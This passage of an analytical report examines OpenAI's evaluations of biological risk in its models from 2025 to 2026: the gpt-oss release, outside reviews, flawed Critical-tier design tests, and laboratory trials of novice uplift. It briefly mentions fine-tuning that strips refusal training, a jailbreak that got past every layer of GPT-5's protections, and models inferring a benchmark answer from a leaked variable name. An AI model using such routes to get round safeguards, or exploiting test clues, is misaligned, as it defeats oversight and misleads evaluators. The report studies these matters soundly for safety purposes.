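The researchers also did not restore the biology data that OpenAI had removed from the original training data by filtering out hazardous material and cutting some biology datasets roughly in half. The cut seems to have had little effect, because o4-mini, whose training data was not cut this way, did about as well on biology as gpt-oss. An attacker might therefore gain little by restoring the data, although the researchers did not rule out some further improvement.

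#### The outside review

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method. They read an early draft and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent.

One of the three urgent recommendations OpenAI rejected was to stop using ProtocolQA in deciding whether a model is High. The reviewers considered the test a poor measure of real laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI replied that it gave "a unique safety signal" and that dropping it would leave a major gap. This helps explain the earlier decisions about o1 and o3, which relied heavily on ProtocolQA's 108 questions because it was the main test on which those models fell short of experts.

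OpenAI reported no test of whether gpt-oss reached the Critical threshold. The fine-tuned model was weaker than o3 on most tests, so it was unlikely to have reached it. But the study assumed a sophisticated attacker while testing for the help a novice would need. Wallace and colleagues noted that preparing their training data probably takes more expertise than a novice has. Someone with that expertise might be more interested in developing a novel threat, and none of the study's benchmarks measured help with that.

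### Why a precautionary High was harder for open weights

Both gpt-5-thinking and the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored close to o3 on SecureBio's benchmarks, but OpenAI treated only gpt-5-thinking as High, partly because gpt-oss was weaker at debugging protocols. OpenAI's main reason for the precaution was that it expected to make gpt-5-thinking more capable through updates. However, other people can also improve an open-weight model, and OpenAI cannot control when they do.

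The designation also had very different consequences. OpenAI runs GPT-5 on its own computers, so it can screen conversations, ban users and fix weaknesses after release. The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that got past every layer of GPT-5's protections, and OpenAI was patching it when it published the system card. Developers can also build GPT-5 into their own products, which they could not do with earlier models that OpenAI treated as High. OpenAI can ask these developers to identify individual users and can cut off users who repeatedly seek dangerous help. If gpt-5-thinking was not really High, the main drawbacks of the precaution were the money spent and some unnecessary refusals.

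None of these safeguards work for a model that people run on their own computers. OpenAI cannot see the conversations or ban accounts, and protecting published weights from theft is pointless. The only remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse, and Wallace and colleagues had shown that an attacker could undo this with further training. They expected that safe releases would eventually need new methods, such as ways to prevent users from training a model for certain tasks.

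OpenAI can release a model designated High only with adequate safeguards, so designating gpt-oss High as a precaution would probably have prevented its release. As with ChatGPT agent and the Critical level, OpenAI accepted a designation without proof when it could still release the product, but not when the designation would have had much more serious consequences for the company.

There is a good argument for the opposite approach, which is to require a larger margin of safety for open-weight models. If OpenAI wrongly treats a hosted model as below High, it can add safeguards later, but it cannot take back published weights. OpenAI did not say how large the margin was for gpt-oss. It compared gpt-oss with o3, which it had described as "on the cusp" of High.

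The best argument for the release is that withholding gpt-oss would have reduced the risk very little. On most tests, OpenAI found another open-weight model that was already about as good, and it probably underestimated the other models because it had not fine-tuned them. But the framework's fixed 2021 baseline for High takes no account of rival models. Wallace and colleagues also warned that a series of open-weight releases could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without any single large step.

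The release seems defensible given the evidence available in August 2025, mainly because comparable models were already available, but that defence gets weaker if every developer relies on it.

The recommendations OpenAI published from METR, SecureBio and Kang concern the testing method. None addresses why OpenAI applied the precaution to one model and not the other. *STREAM (ChemBio)* makes the more general point that detailed reporting is especially important for open-weight models because their release is often irreversible.

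### What outsiders can check

Researchers from METR, SecureBio, GovAI and elsewhere developed the STREAM reporting standard in consultation with 23 experts, some of them from AI companies. Its criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the test works, how the company got the best performance from the model, the scores, the human baselines, and how the company interpreted the results. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the company can show it to an independent body and publish its statement. The standard applies only to the reporting, so a company could do well by clearly describing a bad test.

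Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had all helped to write the STREAM standard, applied it to reports from three companies, including OpenAI's card for o3, in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). They invited the companies to dispute the scores. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA and 8 of 22 for the long-form questions. Anthropic's best result for a single test was 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19, so OpenAI was among the better reporters.

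Seven of the criteria were not met by any company for any test. No company printed an example question, fully described how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or specified what result would prove its conclusion wrong.

One of their examples affects the o3 determination. OpenAI had tested virology with an easier version of SecureBio's test, which had one correct answer per question, and o3 and o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on the harder version, where o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement the easier test had not detected. OpenAI therefore had less information about o3's progress than it appeared to have, though these scores don't show that o3 was High.

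OpenAI switched to the harder version for GPT-5, on SecureBio's advice. It also published a threshold for TroubleshootingBench and explained why it had rejected the most urgent recommendations on gpt-oss. These are real improvements on the o3 card, but outsiders still cannot settle some basic questions:

- In its system cards, OpenAI calls the 54% baseline on ProtocolQA the experts' consensus, but Wallace and colleagues call it the 80th-percentile expert's score.
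- OpenAI describes TroubleshootingBench in both August cards as having three questions per protocol, without mentioning that the baseline comes from only one of the three.
- OpenAI does not say what evidence would have shown that gpt-5-thinking definitely was, or definitely was not, High.

STREAM would also be of limited help in checking a judgment about Critical. Its first version covers benchmarks but not red-teaming or studies of how much a model helps people. It therefore doesn't cover OpenAI's most direct evidence on the expert route, which came from specialists who worked through scenarios with o1 and ChatGPT agent. A company could meet every criterion in the standard and still publish almost nothing about how it ruled out Critical.

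## Late 2025 to summer 2026: the first benchmarks for the Critical tier

After GPT-5, OpenAI treated every new flagship model as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. In May 2026 the company extended the High designation to its fast Instant models, starting with GPT-5.5 Instant (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026). OpenAI's evidence on the Critical tier changed more, from a single general sentence about biology in March 2026 to published tests by July.

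| Model | Date | Biological level | Critical in biology | Evidence or basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | High | No labelled test | Approach carried over from GPT-5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | High | No labelled test | Above the experts' 80% on tacit knowledge if refusals count as correct |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | High | No labelled test | Same result on tacit knowledge |
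| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | High | One general sentence | Four tests of laboratory troubleshooting |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | High | One general sentence | The same four, a biochemistry comparison, two design tests, outside testing |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 5 May 2026 | High | No labelled test | First Instant model treated as High |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | 3 June 2026 | High | Declared below Critical | Four troubleshooting tests and two design tests |
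| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 9 July 2026 | High | Three labelled tests, none above its threshold | Four troubleshooting tests, three design tests, outside testing |

In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI states generally that it uses biological tests as indicators of High and Critical for the whole biological and chemical category. All four tests in the card measure help with laboratory work, so OpenAI ruled out Critical only by implication, as it had for GPT-5.

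The card also left out GPT-5.4 Pro, the strongest version of the model. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* objects that OpenAI released it on the same day without its own system card or, as far as its authors knew, any safety tests. They thought it was probably the best model in the world for several dangerous kinds of work, including biological research. They found the same gap for GPT-5.2 Pro, and a later correction to the post traces the problem back to at least o3-pro. The gap matters more for Critical than for High. OpenAI could extend the High safeguards to a Pro model without testing it, but ruling out Critical capability in the ordinary version doesn't automatically rule it out in a stronger one.

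### GPT-5.5 and outside testers

OpenAI published some scores for GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing power per question as GPT-5.5. One of the new tests measured general knowledge of biochemistry. OpenAI decided in advance that a jump of 30% between models would call for further investigation, and it found a gain of 1.35 percentage points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and of 8.29 points to GPT-5.5 Pro. This kind of test can catch a sudden leap but would miss a series of moderate gains, which is what had led OpenAI to treat ChatGPT agent as High.

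CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, came closest to testing the expert route. It examined whether a version of GPT-5.5 that refused less often could give technical help to biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. It found no sign of a broad increase in such help over the helpful-only GPT-5. This is useful evidence about how much the models had changed since August 2025, but it doesn't establish how much more either one helps an expert than working without such a model.

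SecureBio, which tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 for a week in April, was less reassured. The later version beat all of SecureBio's human expert scores on knowledge questions, and SecureBio concluded that the models' potential to help expert actors with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". SecureBio was using "critical" in its ordinary sense, and OpenAI did not discuss what the finding meant for its own Critical level.

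### The first tests labelled Critical

OpenAI made its first explicit statement about Critical in the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). The card places the model, a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in the life sciences, above the High threshold and below the Critical one. OpenAI did not identify which tests supported the finding that the model was below Critical.

A few weeks later, in a preview of the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI grouped three biological tests under the heading "Capability Threshold: Critical". It kept the grouping in the full card of 9 July. OpenAI hypothesized that "an important bottleneck is novel pathogen design", so it used the three tests to measure that ability, in addition to red-teaming and outside testing. No score reached its indicative threshold, and OpenAI concluded that none of the three GPT-5.6 models needed to be treated as Critical.

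Two of the three tests had already appeared in the GPT-5.5 card without the label. The third, on whether variants of a viral shell will assemble properly, was new, and OpenAI still uses it.

The labels came with thresholds, so for the first time a reader could see what score would worry OpenAI about Critical and how far the model fell short. OpenAI also became clearer about High. It published an indicative threshold for each of the four troubleshooting tests:

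- In virology, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, scored 55.5% against a threshold of 31%.
- On TroubleshootingBench, Sol scored 48.0% against 36.4%.
- On tacit knowledge, the cheaper Terra did best, with 84.1% against 80% when refusals count as correct.
- On ProtocolQA, Sol scored 43.5%, below the threshold of 54%.

OpenAI thought that two of the three tests with scores above the threshold might be saturated. It kept its precautionary High classification, which further laboratory studies might change. It also began to describe 54% on ProtocolQA as the 80th-percentile expert's score, though as recently as April it had called that figure the experts' consensus.

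The Critical finding covered Terra and Luna as well as Sol, but OpenAI published design scores only for Sol. For cybersecurity, it explained that the two smaller models were weaker on related tests, so ruling out Critical capability for Sol ruled it out for them too. It gave no such explanation for biology, where Terra had done better than Sol on one of the tests. It is still reasonable to assume that Sol's design results cover the smaller models, because designing proteins is harder and more technical than answering multiple-choice questions.

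### Novel design as a bottleneck

A bottleneck here is a step that a person must complete to reach the harmful result and would struggle to complete without help. If a model cannot help with such a step, it cannot turn failure into success, however good it is at everything else. OpenAI reasons the same way about the High tier, where it thinks practical laboratory skill is one of the main bottlenecks for novices.

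An expert already has that skill but lacks a working design for a novel threat. Most changes to a biological sequence do nothing useful or do damage, so finding a good one usually means making and testing many variants. A model that could predict the results would remove much of this trial and error, and OpenAI chose its proxies to measure that kind of prediction. Protein tasks fit because a protein's sequence determines what it does, and the DNA task covers gene control, which also depends on sequence. Both kinds of task can be marked automatically and can use harmless molecules, so OpenAI could test for design skill without asking a model to design anything dangerous.

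OpenAI became more cautious about what the proxies could show. In April it wrote that offensive capabilities "likely require" expert knowledge of how sequence relates to function, and that the protein test could measure this knowledge. By July it was saying that the test "may be a proxy" for some dual-use design abilities. In September, OpenAI named a second bottleneck in the GPT-6 Astra system card: creative ideation, or coming up with the idea for a new threat. None of the three tests measures ideation, because each gives the model a well-defined problem.

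The hypothesis also covers only one of the two ways to reach Critical. The other, automation, includes known agents, which need no new design. OpenAI says automation might let someone test many more candidates. Accurate predictions would then matter less, because the system could succeed even if most of its predictions were wrong. Low scores on design tests are therefore weak evidence about the automation route.

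Even on the expert route, the bottleneck may differ among experts. OpenAI reports that SecureBio concluded GPT-5.6 could give substantial uplift to some people, including laboratory experts with limited computing experience, although the model had important weaknesses in judgment and communication. Such an expert might mainly need help running existing design software, which a model could do well even if it were poor at predicting how a protein behaves.

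### The protein test and the DNA test

The protein test gives the model five candidate proteins designed to attach to the same spot on a target protein. The model has to identify the only one that does so in laboratory experiments. The unpublished data cover 492 such spots on 43 targets.

OpenAI made the four wrong candidates hard to reject. Any two of the five candidates have sequences that are at least 85% similar. All five also have a score of at least 0.8 from AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures, and a score that high indicates a confident prediction that the proteins will bind. A model therefore cannot succeed by picking the candidate with the highest score. The model also gets the predicted 3D structures, a computer and a web browser. OpenAI put only one true binder in each set to reflect how rare binders are in practice and to stop models from using shortcuts such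 as grouping similar candidates. It did not tell the model how many binders each set contained.

The DNA test has 550 tasks, 50 for each of 11 transcription factors (proteins that attach to DNA and help turn genes on or off). The language model starts from a random 3,000-letter sequence and has to produce one that the transcription factor will bind strongly. OpenAI compares the result with a design from Ledidi, a free program that uses the gradients of a predictive model to find the changes that should improve a sequence most. A score of 50% would mean that the language model and Ledidi won equally often.

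Neural networks from the BPNet family predict how strongly each DNA design would bind, and the design with the better prediction wins. Nobody makes the DNA in a laboratory. OpenAI took the tasks from Nucleobench, a public benchmark, and also checked the designs with a second type of predictive network where one was available.

### How OpenAI set the thresholds

| | Protein test | DNA test |
|---|---|---|
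| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 3.46% | 12.82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 13.82% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | 3.13% | 13.64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.6% | 13.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0% | 11.27% |
| Threshold in April and June 2026 | 50% | 80% |
| Threshold from July 2026 | 30% | 90% |

OpenAI based the July thresholds on a survey of 20 independent experts and the judgment of its own specialists. It did not publish the survey's questions or the range of answers. The change made the protein test easier to trigger and the DNA test harder to trigger, but every score was so low that either set of thresholds would have given the same result.

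For the protein test, OpenAI argued that biological projects have many steps and that errors compound. If a project needs five steps and each works 30% of the time, all five will work on the first try only about once in 400 projects. This is a good reason to expect little from a model with a low success rate, but it assumes that a failed step ends the project. An expert who notices a failure can try again, and a step that works 30% of the time takes a little over three attempts on average.

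For the DNA test, OpenAI pointed out that Ledidi is simple and available to anyone. Requiring a high win rate makes sense because a model adds little unless it clearly beats the free tool. But the win rate only measures whether the model is better than existing tools, and it could help an expert in other ways. A model that writes worse sequences than Ledidi may still be able to operate Ledidi for someone who can't.

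### Scoring worse than a guess

Picking one of five candidates at random gives the right answer 20% of the time. Every model in the table scored well below that.

The gap is larger than it looks because OpenAI reported the protein score as "pass@4" for all models through GPT-5.6 Sol. This normally means that a task counts as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. Four independent random guesses would all be wrong with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so a program that only guessed would solve about 59% of the tasks. It would have passed OpenAI's original threshold of 50% and scored nearly double the later one of 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.6% corresponds to a success rate of about 2% per attempt, a tenth of the 20% expected from a single random guess.

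A model that knew nothing about protein binding should score close to chance, but these models scored far below it. The most likely explanation is that they were not picking a single candidate. They did not know there was only one binder, and all five candidates came with convincing structures, so a model could reasonably have answered that two, or all five, of them bind. OpenAI does not explain how it marked such answers, but if a model had to name only the one binder, both would be wrong. Under that rule, a model that always named all five would score zero, regardless of what it knew about proteins.

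Under that marking rule, the right baseline is lower than 20%. A program that tossed a coin for each candidate would get all five right once in 32 attempts on average, and would solve about 12% of the tasks if given four attempts at each. Sol also scored below 12%.

Two other explanations are weaker. One is that models refused to answer, but a helpful-only version of Astra also scored 0.0%. The other is that the candidates were misleading, so anyone who trusted the software picked a wrong one more often than by chance. That might push a score somewhat below 20%, but it would be unlikely to leave almost no correct answers.

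So the test measured both whether a model can recognise a binder and whether it guesses that there is only one. This would explain why the scores follow no sensible order, with GPT-5.5 Pro doing worse than the older GPT-5.4, and Astra worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. It would also fit with SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which found that Sol excelled at carrying out protein design workflows. That finding is hard to reconcile with a 2% success rate at choosing between five proteins, although the tasks are different and a model can run a workflow well without being able to predict its results.

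Hiding the number of binders makes the test more realistic, since researchers don't know it either. But OpenAI could have kept the number hidden and asked for a ranking, which would have given the model credit for putting the true binder first. Without a ranking, a score of 0.4% did not support OpenAI's conclusion in April that GPT-5.5 had "minimal capability" to tell binders from non-binders, and this was already clear from the published numbers.

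### Too little movement on the DNA test

The DNA scores are less strange but also uninformative. With 550 tasks, a score near 14% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so most of the differences between models could be noise. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which has extra biology training, scored one to seven points higher than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's four tests of useful life science work, but no higher on the DNA test. Either the extra training added no relevant skill, or the test could not detect the improvement.

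Ledidi may also have had an advantage. It needs a predictive model to guide it, and OpenAI doesn't say which one it used. If it was the same BPNet model that judged the designs, Ledidi was directly optimizing the score used to judge it, while the language model had to rely on what it had learned about biology. Losing to Ledidi most of the time would then be weak evidence that a model designs DNA badly.

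### Why OpenAI retired both tests

OpenAI last reported both tests in September 2026, in the card for Astra, and described them as interim measures it had already been working to replace.

It found the main problem with the protein test by reading transcripts of models' attempts. The software environment contained a variable whose name included the phrase "single_true", and some unfinished versions of a model inferred from the name that each set had one binder. A model that knew this could score 20% per attempt by guessing, enough to exceed the 30% threshold over four attempts without any knowledge of proteins. OpenAI did not publish the scores of those versions or say whether GPT-5.6 Sol could have seen the variable. Sol's rise to 7.6% might therefore reflect greater ability in biology, a greater tendency to name a single candidate, or the clue in the variable name.

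A more basic flaw in the DNA test was that it treated BPNet's predictions as the right answers. A high score meant that BPNet predicted a design would bind, but nobody had checked whether it did. OpenAI expected it to become harder to tell whether a strong model was improving at biology or copying BPNet's mistakes, so it decided to focus on tests based on laboratory measurements instead.

Both of OpenAI's explanations concern errors that would make a model look more capable than it is. Underestimating a model is more dangerous when judging that it is below Critical, and both tests could do so. Because the number of binders was hidden, even a knowledgeable model could score near zero. BPNet could also give too low a score to a design that would actually bind well, if the design was unlike its training sequences. OpenAI did not discuss either possibility.

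### Rule-outs that relied on the retired tests

The retirements weaken the evidence OpenAI had for its earlier determinations, more for some models than for others, but they do not show that any earlier model was Critical.

Two of the three tests OpenAI used for GPT-5.6 Sol no longer count. Sol scored below the threshold on the third, and has since done so on two of the replacement tests. The rule-out for Sol is therefore better supported now than in July, when the "0 out of 3" that OpenAI cited was closer to 0 out of 1 as evidence. In August, OpenAI again treated updated versions of Sol and Luna as High, with the same safeguards. It distinguishes them from the originals by month of release.

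OpenAI made no explicit finding on whether GPT-5.5 reached the Critical tier, so there was no finding to invalidate. The model has since scored below the threshold on the remaining test, and CAISI's comparison with GPT-5 is unaffected.

The retirement of two tests weakened the determination for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 most. OpenAI declared the model below Critical based on six biology tests. Four measure laboratory troubleshooting, and the other two are the design tests it later retired. OpenAI has published no result for this model on any other design test. The model's similarity to GPT-5.5 is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI trained it specifically to be better at biology and not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. OpenAI limits access to approved organisations and monitors for misuse, but does not automatically block unsafe answers as the model produces them. Those controls are reasonable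 for a research tool rated High, but OpenAI designed them on the assumption that the model was not Critical, and did not mention revisiting that assumption when it retired the tests.

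## Laboratory evidence from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's benchmarks for High and Critical use questions and computer tasks in place of work with real cells and equipment. From late 2025, several groups, including OpenAI, published experiments in which people or robots did such work with a model's help. Some tested beginners, which is relevant to the High threshold. Others examined what a model can contribute to expert work or to an automated laboratory, which is relevant to Critical, although these experiments all used harmless materials.

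### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices in a biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience either to use the internet with AI tools blocked (76 people) or to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (77 people).

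Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and trained them only in safety and in using AI models. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

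The researchers preregistered their main measure, which was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but met it among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The group with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with models than without.

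Because few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The most likely effect is a modest benefit, but the data are also compatible with a somewhat lower success rate or with one more than twice as high. The researchers had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than a preregistered one. In its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, which ran the trial, describes the overall pattern as a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

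The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks.

Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had also expected more people to succeed. On average, they predicted that 12% would succeed without models and 27% with them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts. They forecast that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. This trial's estimate is well below fivefold.

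### What the trial means for the High ratings

This trial matches the definition of High better than the question sets in OpenAI's system cards do. OpenAI measures a novice's uplift against the tools available in 2021. The trial's control group, which had search engines and YouTube but no AI, is close to that baseline. Most participants were undergraduates, and half were from biological subjects, so many had something like the "basic relevant technical background" that OpenAI specifies. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block some answers.

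When the trial began, the available OpenAI models included o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI had judged below High. GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High, became available on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues do not list ChatGPT agent among the models they used. The results therefore mainly reflect models of o3's generation.

The trial's results are consistent with both OpenAI's judgment that o3 was below High and its warning that o3 was "on the cusp", but they cannot prove either. The interval includes effects that most people would call meaningful, and OpenAI has never said how many novices must succeed for a model to count as High. If AI had enabled one extra person in a hundred to complete the core tasks, the trial would on average have recorded less than one additional success.

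The trial is even weaker evidence about newer models. Hong and colleagues warn that models, interfaces and people's skill in using them are all changing, and that their results may not be suitable for estimating "worst-case frontier risk". OpenAI said in July 2026 that further laboratory studies might change its precautionary High rating for GPT-5.6. The trial found a modest effect from models a year older, which neither justifies removing that rating nor confirms it. That effect also cannot support OpenAI's firmer determination in November that the GPT-6.2 models were High.

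The researchers also did not require participants to obtain materials from suppliers, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous process. The trial could not measure any help a model might give with these parts of a real project, and success in it does not show that someone could complete a whole project alone.

When OpenAI released o1-preview, it was preparing a laboratory study with Los Alamos National Laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, published in December 2025, gave Los Alamos staff with no laboratory experience a benign genetic engineering task. It defines real uplift as AI raising a beginner's skills enough to perform a complex task competently. This standard is more demanding than a better quiz score and closer to what the High threshold is about.

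The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported a larger effect on an earlier stage, writing a protocol. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of model testing. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI models and the internet than with the internet alone. AISI also said its internal studies had found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

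The fivefold figure may be consistent with the trial, because writing a protocol comes before most of the physical work, and Hong and colleagues also found that AI helped people get started. AISI's statement about novices succeeding is harder to compare with the trial's results without knowing how many succeeded and what they could do without AI.

### Whether benchmark scores predict laboratory success

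METR (2026) notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In the trial, however, novices with access to o3 and similar models were no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks than novices without them.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, found a much larger effect on computer-based work. It compared novices with and without AI models on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with an expert baseline, they also outperformed experts who had only the internet.

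The lower bound of that interval is almost the same as the upper bound of the interval from the laboratory trial. The two ratios are not directly comparable, since one measures accuracy on questions and the other measures success at physical tasks. But the contrast suggests that much of the help people get with computer-based tasks does not carry over to laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons. Benchmarks do not test manual skill, which people may learn better by watching others. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Experts also write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the cloning task, people with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the right ones no more often than people without it, because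 models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and reagents.

Another possibility is that participants did not use the models as well as they could have. Two in five never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. But in the laboratory trial, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so simply using them more may not help.

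Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, had suggested in his 2024 criticism of OpenAI's tests that a model's own score could instead understate how much it helps a person. The newer evidence suggests that such a score can either overstate or understate that help.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models already give novices substantial uplift on tasks once reserved for trained practitioners, while Hong and colleagues conclude that benchmarks may overestimate how much AI helps novices in a laboratory. Both teams want more studies of people using models. The laboratory result is more relevant to a High determination, because someone has to physically make the threat. A high benchmark score is still a good reason to take precautions and run a laboratory study.

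OpenAI has continued to use benchmarks to show progress in laboratory help. It reports that its life science model GPT-Rosalind scored 63.2% on LabWorkBench, a test of assistance with real laboratory protocols, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. The trial does not show how many more experiments would succeed as a result of that gain of about seven points.

Benchmarks may be better predictors for experts than for novices. Experts can write a precise question, reject a bad answer and put a good one into practice, so they face fewer of the problems that limited the novices. Hong and colleagues suggest this could explain why their results differ from reports of AI working successfully with trained researchers.

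### GPT-5 as a source of ideas for experts

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (December 2025) describes work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, on a common and harmless cloning method. The two companies asked GPT-5 to make the method more efficient. The final version produced 79 times as many correct clones as the original from the same amount of DNA.

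GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations in each of five rounds. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reports that human scientists carried out the protocols and gave the results back to the model, which then suggested new ones. The scientists used standard prompts and gave no scientific guidance beyond answering clarifying questions, so OpenAI credits the new ideas to GPT-5. In one separate round, the model suggested 13 ways to improve the step in which bacteria take up the DNA.

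Most of the gain came from a simple change in how to handle the bacteria, which improved efficiency 36-fold. Other researchers had already published a similar approach. In the more original change, GPT-5 added two proteins to the reaction that joins the DNA, which improved efficiency 2.6-fold. OpenAI believes nobody had used this combination in a practical method before, but it does not expect the new reaction to replace the standard one for most purposes. Many of the variations that did well in the first screening had smaller effects when the scientists repeated them.

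This is good evidence that GPT-5 could give trained scientists useful new ideas, an ability that none of the question sets in its system card had measured. It is weaker evidence of uplift, because OpenAI compared the new method with the standard protocol and did not report what scientists would have achieved in the same number of attempts without GPT-5. People also chose a problem with a clear numerical goal and experiments that took only a day or two.

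The result falls far short of the expert route to Critical. GPT-5 improved a technique that experts already had and did not design any organism. Better techniques might still help an expert develop a new threat, and OpenAI acknowledges that the results may have implications for biosecurity.

### Virus genomes designed by a specialist model

A team at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, led by Brian Hie and Samuel King, came closer to designing something biologically new. They used their own specialist model, Evo, which is trained on DNA sequences and can write new ones. With it, they designed complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. An earlier paper had included whole-genome designs by Evo 2, but McCarty notes in *AI-Designed Phages* that nobody had built or tested those in a laboratory.

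The team started from a well-known phage with 11 genes and about 5,400 letters of DNA. Evo generated thousands of candidate genomes. Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025) reports that the researchers tested 285 designs and 16 worked, a little under 6%. Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026) describes these 16 as exceptional, which could give the impression that many others worked less well.

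Some of the new phages were fitter than the natural one. The most unusual had 392 mutations compared with its closest natural relative, enough to count as a new species under some classification rules. A mixture of the phages also killed three strains of bacteria that were resistant to the original phage.

The researchers contributed a great deal. They gave Evo extra training on relatives of the original phage, adjusted its prompts, wrote software to find genes in its output, decided which traits a promising genome should have, and built and tested the candidates. A review of the 2025 preprint on PREreview praised the laboratory work but said that the lack of explicit baselines made it hard to judge how much the generative model had contributed. Evolution may also have helped. Simon Jackson, who studies phage therapy at Waikato University, said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to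 generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* that half of the working phages had acquired further mutations.

*Science* published the paper in August 2026. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist at Pompeu Fabra University who commented on it, thought the risk was lower than with ordinary language models, because researchers have to test each design in a laboratory and most designs fail. Hie, who has made Evo 2 freely available, argued that existing pathogens are a greater danger because they are easier to obtain and produce, but he acknowledged that someone could misuse a modified version of the model.

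García Ojalvo's argument is more reassuring about an amateur than about a well-equipped laboratory, which can clearly test 285 designs. But the phage genome is very small. According to CAS, as genomes get longer, the number of designs researchers must build and test rises much faster than the cost of computing. *From prompts to genomes* notes that a plausible-looking sequence may not produce a working organism, and that greater novelty makes it harder to predict whether it will.

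The phages are also far from meeting the Critical definition. They infect bacteria and are harmless to humans, the team excluded human viruses from Evo's training data, and the model's users were among the field's leading experts. The work does show that the definition depends heavily on the word "novel", which OpenAI does not define. A virus can be different enough to count as a separate species and still be 93% identical to a known one.

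OpenAI's framework covers only its own models, so it does not apply to Evo. But a general-purpose model could help people use specialist ones. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can increasingly do some biological design work themselves and can "raise the ceiling" for experts by letting them test and improve far more designs. OpenAI's retired DNA test did not measure this kind of help.

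### GPT-5 and an automated laboratory

In the experiment most relevant to the automation route, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and gave the model the goal of making a harmless test protein more cheaply. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, uses the contents of broken-open cells, so the reaction contains no living organisms.

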